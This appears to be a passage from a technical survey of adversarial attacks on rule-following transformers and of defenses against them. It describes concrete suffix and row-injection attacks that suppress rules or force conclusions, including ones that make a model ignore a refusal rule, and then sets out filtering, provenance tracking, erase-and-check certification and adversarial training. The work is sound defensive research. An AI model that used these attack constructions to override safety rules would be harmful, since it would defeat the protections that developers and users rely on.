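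Even the clearer results don't show how adversarial suffixes work. In the hand-built layer, the suppression row (D, −E) cancels the rule for the stick while getting no more attention than the rule does. A boost of M = 3 still overcomes the suppression, because the rule then has three times the weight of the suppression row and the stick gets a value of 1.45. Boosting can therefore repair a failure that wasn't caused by a loss of attention.

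A direct test would use suffixes that already make GPT-2 skip a recipe. Researchers would restore the attention on that recipe to its normal level. If the model then applied the recipe, attention would be part of the explanation. They would also have to lower the attention by the same amount without a suffix and see whether the model skips the recipe.

### Errors without an attacker

Language models also miss deductions when nobody is trying to mislead them. How often they do depends mainly on the size of the problem and whether the model reasons before answering.

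In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave eight models Horn problems made of invented words. Each problem had 4 to 128 rules and asked whether one proposition followed. In the unprovable problems, some rule still concluded that proposition, but the derivation was broken at one point. They presented every problem in two wordings, "If a and b, then c" and "c holds whenever a and b hold". The table gives the percentage of problems that three of the models got right in both wordings.

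| Model | 4 rules | 8 rules | 16 rules | 32 rules | 64 rules | 128 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.5 | 69.0 | 46.5 | 42.5 | 40.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0 | 55.0 | 39.5 | 36.0 | 44.5 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 58.5 | 46.5 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 27.0 |

Half the problems are provable, so a model that always answers "no" would score 50% on this measure, and one that guesses each answer independently would score 25%. With 32 rules, the ordinary accuracy of all eight models was within four percentage points of chance.

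These figures come from models that could only reply yes or no, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. GPT-5 got about 60% of the answers right under these conditions, although it had solved all of Roy and colleagues' problems when it could reason at length.

A model's layers limit how many steps it can perform, and this limit, which Vompa and Tammet also discuss, can explain part of the difference. But eight rules allow at most eight useful steps, and large language models usually have dozens of layers, so the early decline probably has more to do with what the models learned than with their capacity.

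On small problems, reasoning almost eliminates the errors. *PrologMCP* (2026), which connects language models to the programming language Prolog, tests them on 400 rule problems of up to five steps. GPT-4.1 scored below 80% at every depth when it answered directly, while the reasoning model o4-mini got 99.8% of all answers right. GPT-4.1 reached 100% when it only translated the problems and Prolog did the deduction.

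Large problems remain difficult even for reasoning models. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight such models, released between February and April 2026, on 2,400 problems of up to 22 steps. The rules contain variables but no negation or recursion. Most models scored near chance beyond depth 10. The best, GPT-5.5, stayed accurate up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 came second and was near chance at depth 22.

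These problems are larger than their depth suggests, because the proofs branch. At depth 20, a typical problem has 1,820 rules and 4,855 facts, and the proof needs all of them. A model that made each deduction correctly 99.9% of the time would complete only about 16% of proofs with 1,820 deductions. A Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in about half a second.

The models may also have stopped too early. At depth 20, the input is about 46,000 tokens long, and a proof that mentions every rule and fact would be about as long. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, so they probably didn't write out the whole proof.

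Most models answered "unprovable" more often as the problems grew. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of 100 provable queries, reporting support as missing when it was present. In the terms used for the attacks, these are failures to apply a rule, and they occur without a hostile suffix. Correct answers could also rest on faulty reasoning. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at this depth, but only 34 of the accompanying reasoning summaries identified the missing fact.

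Longer proofs come with longer prompts, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second experiment to separate the two. They asked four open models questions of different depths about the same set of rules and facts:

| Steps needed | Accuracy, prompt grows with depth | Typical prompt length | Accuracy, same long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 tokens | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 tokens | 77.3% |
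| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 tokens | 68.3% |

The prompts in the last column are about 2,600 tokens long. Accuracy fell by almost 14 points in the longer prompt even for looking up a stated fact (first row). The hand-built layer also loses valid conclusions when the prompt contains too many valid rows, but the models' errors could have other causes. Anyone running an attack experiment on long rule sets would have to subtract these ordinary errors before attributing missing conclusions to the suffix.

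These three evaluations measure whether models can apply rules, but not whether they still follow them when given a conflicting instruction. The rules in the Llama experiment took a single step: if the question is about cats, give the fixed reply. A lack of deductive skill is therefore unlikely to explain why one extra sentence made the models ignore them.

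## Can correct rule-following be guaranteed when part of the prompt is hostile?

For the hand-built reasoner, a few checks on the input guarantee that hostile rows never remove a conclusion. Preventing an attacker from adding false premises also requires a record of who supplied each row. Trained transformers have no comparable guarantee, though researchers have proved weaker statements about them. A developer can instead leave the deductions to a conventional program.

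### Repairing the hand-built reasoner

The attacks derived from the construction rely on entries that no rule or fact contains, such as −3. A program that runs before the network can find such entries and either reject the whole row or round them to 0 or 1. The table shows both options for the crafting example, where the correct next state is {A, B, D, E}. The rounding threshold is 1/2.

| Attack | Harmful row | Row after rounding | Next state with rounding | Next state with rejection |
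|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact amnesia | (**0**, −3A) | (**0**, **0**) | {A, B, D, E} | {A, B, D, E} |
| Rule suppression | (D, −E) | (D, **0**) | {A, B, D, E} | {A, B, D, E} |
| State coercion | (**0**, 3F − 3(A + B + C + D + E)) | (**0**, F) | {A, B, D, E, F} | {A, B, D, E} |

Rounding makes the amnesia and suppression rows harmless, because a rule without a conclusion adds nothing. But it turns the coercion row into the fact F, which still gives the player a fishing rod without string or a stick, so rejecting the row is safer than rounding it.

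One could try to build the check into the network by placing a copy of its rounding block before the attention head. That block removes negative and very large entries, but it is linear between 1/3 and 2/3, and an entry of 0.5 passes through unchanged. An attacker could use fractional entries to produce a half-derived proposition, which the correctness theorem doesn't cover. An exact check needs an ordinary comparison outside the network.

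The program also has to limit the number of rows, because enough padding, even if valid, makes the layer lose conclusions. With μ = 8 and λ = 6, the theorem covers 12 rows. The crafting example uses seven of them by its third pass (four rules and three states), which leaves five for the user. The program should reject a request with more than five user rows, because deleting the oldest rows instead would let the user push the rules out of the prompt.

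Even a valid row can cause an error if it comes last, because the layer takes its current state from the last row. If a user ends the prompt with the rule C → F, the layer treats {F} as the state, and its next output is {A, D, F}. The player has a fishing rod without the string the rule requires. Xue and colleagues exclude this case from their attack problem, but in a deployed system the program has to prevent it by writing the fact row itself, after the user's rows.

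These measures give every input the form the theorem requires, so the layer applies the system's and the user's premises exactly. Since adding premises never removes a Horn conclusion, hostile rows can no longer cause amnesia or suppression.

### Trusted and untrusted rows

A user can still add F as a fact or A → F as a rule. The layer accepts both, because a row doesn't show who wrote it.

This affects how a developer should write the rules. If a program blocks a reply whenever "refuse" is in the final state, no added premise can unblock it. But a user can get a reply from a program that permits one whenever "allowed" is in the final state just by adding "allowed" as a fact.

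The simplest protection is to mask the user's rows by giving them an attention weight of exactly zero. The output then depends only on the system's premises, so it is sound as well as complete. But the user's rows usually contain information that the rules need. With those rows masked, a player couldn't report having a sheep, and a rule about bomb-building would never apply, because the question about bombs is in the user's message.

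A less drastic option is to accept no rules from users, and only facts from a fixed list U. Every possible run then lies between two runs that the developer can compute in advance. If Φ is the set of the system's own facts, the state after t steps contains Applyᵗ[Γ](Φ) and is contained in Applyᵗ[Γ](Φ ∪ U), where Applyᵗ means t applications of Apply. One run from Φ ∪ U therefore checks every combination of facts that users may claim. Suppose the system supplies no items and players may claim a sheep, wool or string. Forward chaining from all three gives {A, B, C}, so none of the eight combinations leads to a fishing rod.

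A developer who wants to accept users' rules too can track which conclusions depend on them. Each proposition gets a second copy, marked with a star, that means "this follows from trusted premises alone". The system's rule C ∧ E → F becomes two rules, one with stars and one without, and its facts assert both copies. The program lets users' rows mention only the unstarred propositions. If the final state contains F but not F\*, the fishing rod depends on something the user claimed. The same construction works because the new rules are still Horn rules. Adding the starred copies doubles the propositions from 6 to 12 and the rules from 4 to 8, so each row gets longer and the rules use up more of the length limit.

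All these options require the program to know where each row came from. It has to determine this from the channel the row arrived through, because an attacker can write "this message is from the developer". Increasing attention to trusted rows, as in the boosting experiments, is weaker than any of these options because it doesn't limit how large an entry the attacker can use.

### Why these repairs don't carry over to trained models

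A filter for 0s and 1s requires a known code in which valid and invalid inputs differ. A language model's embeddings have no such code, since every token in its vocabulary is a valid input. The suffixes that misled GPT-2 consisted entirely of ordinary tokens. Rules that a model learned during safety training also have no row that a program could mark as trusted. Xue and colleagues point out that their framework excludes these rules and covers only those in the prompt.

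The small trained reasoners receive rows of 0s and 1s, so a filter would stop the derived attacks on them. Correct rule-following on the remaining inputs would still be unproven, because nobody has proved that the trained weights implement Apply.

For one prompt with 16 propositions, a researcher could test every possible added row. A row has 32 binary digits, which gives about 4.3 billion candidates. With 64 propositions, there are about 3.4 · 10³⁸ candidates. Each new set of rules also requires another search, so a general guarantee needs a method other than testing each input.

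### Can a program verify a transformer?

To guarantee that a transformer never makes a certain error, we must prove that no input causes it. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study how hard it is to determine whether such an input exists. They ask whether a program can decide, for any given transformer encoder, if some input makes it output 1. In a safety check, an output of 1 could mean that the encoder accepted a prompt it should have rejected.

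| Encoders | Input length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average-hard attention | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| The same, with about log n bits of precision for input length n | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Any computable class that includes those in the first row | At most n | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how n is written |
| Fixed number of bits, periodic position encoding | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
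| Fixed number of bits, any position encoding | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

"Undecidable" means no program can answer the question correctly for every encoder in the class. For an NP-complete problem, a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. The problem in the third row is NP-complete if the length limit is written in unary, where a limit of n is written as n strokes. It is NEXPTIME-complete if the limit is written in binary, where 20 digits are enough for a limit of a million.

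A language model has a limited context and computes with a fixed number of bits, so whether a hostile suffix exists is decidable in principle. But exhaustive search is infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ suffixes of 20 tokens.

These results concern methods that must work for every encoder in a class, so they provide little information about any particular network. The undecidability proof uses encoders whose position encoding includes the sum of all positions so far and whose attention scores pass through a feedforward network. The hand-built reasoner has neither feature, and three short inequalities prove it correct. Sälzer and colleagues also note that their theorem does not rule out incomplete methods, which never certify an incorrect network but may fail to certify a correct one.

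### Proofs about the weights of a trained network

General methods require so much computation that it can help to work out how a particular network operates and use this to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no feedforward block. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest.

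The networks' average accuracy over all inputs is 99.92%. Gross and colleagues found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most attention. They used this explanation to write proofs of different lengths. In each proof, a program computes a minimum accuracy from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the minimum holds.

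| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Cost grows with the square of the vocabulary size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof saves work by grouping inputs. The order of the first three numbers hardly affects these networks, so the proof checks only sequences with at most three different values and assumes the least favourable order.

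Shorter proofs give weaker results because a trained network contains small components that the explanation doesn't cover. The proof has to assume that the errors from these components combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in practice. In one of the short proofs, a cruder treatment of the unexplained parts lowers the proved accuracy from 63.3% to 0.0003%. Gross and colleagues call this compounding a key challenge for the method, and it would get worse with more layers.

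A minimum average accuracy also doesn't guarantee correct answers when an attacker chooses the input. A network with 99.92% accuracy gets about 13,400 of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs wrong, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. A proved accuracy of 95.31% allows almost 790,000 errors. A guarantee against hostile prompts would require a proof that covers every input of the permitted form.

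*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a general test of explanations, since a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. The hand-built reasoner is the ideal case. Its explanation is that attention counts missing conditions, and the proof needs only the sizes of μ and λ. To prove the same for a trained Horn reasoner, researchers would have to find that count in its weights, then show that layer normalization and all the unexplained components together never move a value across the rounding threshold.

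### Certificates against added tokens

A guarantee can come from outside the model's weights. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) screens prompts before they reach a language model, using a procedure called erase-and-check. The procedure runs a filter that classifies text as harmful or safe, first on the full prompt, then with the last token erased, then with the last two erased, and so on up to d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions as harmful, the procedure rejects the prompt.

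If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. So if the filter recognizes the original as harmful, the procedure also rejects every such attacked version, just as a Horn conclusion still holds when facts are added.

The share of harmful requests that this covers equals the filter's accuracy on requests without a suffix. On a standard set of harmful prompts, that accuracy was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a smaller language model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. With up to 20 erased tokens, the procedure also accepted 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

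Erasing text can turn a safe prompt into a harmful one. For example, removing the last word of "How do I build a bomb shelter?" leaves "How do I build a bomb". Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms on safe prompts by training DistilBERT to classify shortened versions of them as safe. That can't help here, because the shortened text is itself a harmful request that the filter should catch.

Covering other positions takes many more checks. Against a suffix, the number of checks grows in proportion to d. Covering one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes about 2,000 checks, and if the attacker can scatter 20 tokens throughout the prompt, the number exceeds 10²⁰. Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and still detects more than 90% of attacked prompts, but without the certificate. No version covers an attacker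 who rewords the request instead of adding to it.

Kumar and colleagues certify a verdict about a prompt and don't apply their method to deduction, but the same argument works there. Suppose a program runs a Horn reasoner on the prompt as received and again with the last 1, 2, …, d rows erased, each time adding the correct facts at the end. If the attacker appended at most d rows, one of these runs uses the original prompt. If the reasoner handles that prompt correctly, the union of all the final states contains every correct conclusion.

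In the crafting example, take the harmful row (D, −E) and d = 2:

| Rows erased | Final state |
|---|---|
| None | {A, B, C, D} |
| The harmful row | {A, B, C, D, E, F} |
| The harmful row and C ∧ E → F | {A, B, C, D, E} |

The union contains all six propositions, so the attack fails. The union would also be correct without an attack, because erasing genuine rules never adds a conclusion. This protection also works for trained reasoners, since it requires only a correct answer to the original prompt.

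Taking the union of the final states doesn't protect soundness, because a false proposition that the attacker forces into one run also enters the union. The intersection would exclude it, since one of the runs is correct. But the intersection here is {A, B, C, D}, which lacks the stick and the fishing rod. A developer can therefore use this method to guarantee that no correct conclusion is missing or that no false one appears, but not both.

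### Training against attacks

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs, labeled with the correct answers, to a model's training data. Researchers understand its effects best for in-context linear regression. In this task, the prompt lists example pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is a fixed linear function of the vector xᵢ, and the model has to predict the value for a new vector x_q. The task resembles Horn inference in that attention combines items listed in the prompt into an answer.

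In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) prove that an attacker can force any prediction from a one-layer linear transformer, which uses raw attention scores without softmax, by replacing a single example. The theorem holds at every stage of training, but it assumes a particular starting point, infinitely many training tasks and infinitely small training steps.

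The attack is easy to calculate for the fully trained network, whose prediction is

c · Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

for some positive constant c. Let S be the sum over the examples that the attacker leaves alone. To force the prediction y_bad, the attacker picks a random vector x_adv and sets

y_adv = (y_bad / c − S) / (x_adv · x_q)

The denominator is nonzero with probability 1. Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the network's inability to identify and remove outliers. The hand-built Horn reasoner has the same weakness because it also adds contributions without checking their size.

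In tests on larger, GPT-2-style transformers with eight layers, an attacker could also control the model, often by changing one example out of 40. Adversarial training helped considerably, and models trained against three changed examples also became much more robust against seven. Training against changes to the vectors xᵢ barely reduced accuracy on clean prompts. These experiments used a simple task and don't rule out a stronger attack.

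Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, prove a bound for adversarial training itself. Their attacker appends M examples to the prompt and can shift each added vector by at most a fixed distance ε, without changing the labels. This limit stands for the limited vocabulary of a real attacker. For a linear transformer that trained against M_train added examples and faces M_test of them, the average squared error is at most

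O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

Here N is the number of original examples and d is the number of entries in each vector. The bound assumes that M_train and M_test are at most proportional to N, that ε is proportional to √d, and that the inputs have bounded variance. It also assumes that training minimizes an upper limit on the error under attack, because the error itself is too hard to analyze.

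If M_test quadruples, doubling M_train keeps the last term the same. Fu and colleagues conclude that training against suffixes of length about √M is enough to resist suffixes of length M.

This describes how the bound grows, but it doesn't guarantee good predictions. The detailed version of the bound contains the term 2 Tr(Λ), where Tr(Λ) is the sum of the variances of the input's entries. A model that ignored the prompt and always predicted 0 would have an average error of ½ Tr(Λ), so the bound is always at least four times that error.

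The experiments give more practical support. Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters against suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search method that Xue and colleagues adapted. Training with 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every setting. In tests with the same search method, the success rate rose with √M_test / M_train, as the theory suggests, with correlations above 0.7 for all five models.

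The pattern was less consistent for other methods. For Llama-3, the correlation was 0.26 for one method and zero for another. Adversarial training lowered the success rate of PAIR, an attack that doesn't use suffixes, on the model Vicuna from 84% to 42% at best, and training on longer suffixes didn't lower it further.

Neither theory covers Horn rules. A regression model can give a slightly wrong answer, and the theory measures the average size of such errors. But in a proof state, one wrong digit can remove the refusal that a safety rule requires, so a corresponding theorem for Horn rules would have to show that no permitted suffix changes any digit.

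### Leaving the deductions to a solver

The strongest guarantee for the inference itself comes from using a conventional solver instead of a transformer. Logic-LM and LINC (both 2023) have a language model translate a problem into logical formulas and pass them to such a solver. More recent work takes the same approach, including the *PrologMCP* experiments, in which GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly once it only had to translate. For Horn rules, the solver can be a short forward-chaining program, which has no attention weights to divert, no sums to cancel, and no need for a fixed limit on the number of rules.

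The translation remains open to attack. If a hostile sentence makes the language model leave out D → E, the solver validly concludes from the remaining rules that the player has no stick, which is the same result as in rule suppression. If the language model wrongly translates a sentence as "the player has a fishing rod", the solver treats that as a fact.

A developer can keep the rules out of the attacker's reach by translating them once, before any user is involved, and having a person check the result. At run time, the language model translates only the user's facts, and the program accepts only facts on a fixed list. The repaired reasoner's two bounds on the proof state also apply here, so no translation error can disable a rule.

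A translation error can still prevent a rule from applying by leaving out the fact that triggers it. The rule "if the user asks about building bombs, then refuse" has no effect if the translation doesn't record that the user asked. Deciding whether the user asked is a classification task, so erase-and-check can protect it. If the filter recognizes a harmful request in its original form and the attacker adds at most d tokens at the end, the program records the triggering fact and the solver derives "refuse".

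This guarantee covers only requests that the filter already recognizes, not reworded versions of them. It also covers only the proof state, not the reply. If the program passes "refuse" back to a language model as an instruction in the prompt, a hostile suffix can make the model ignore it, so the program itself has to block the reply.
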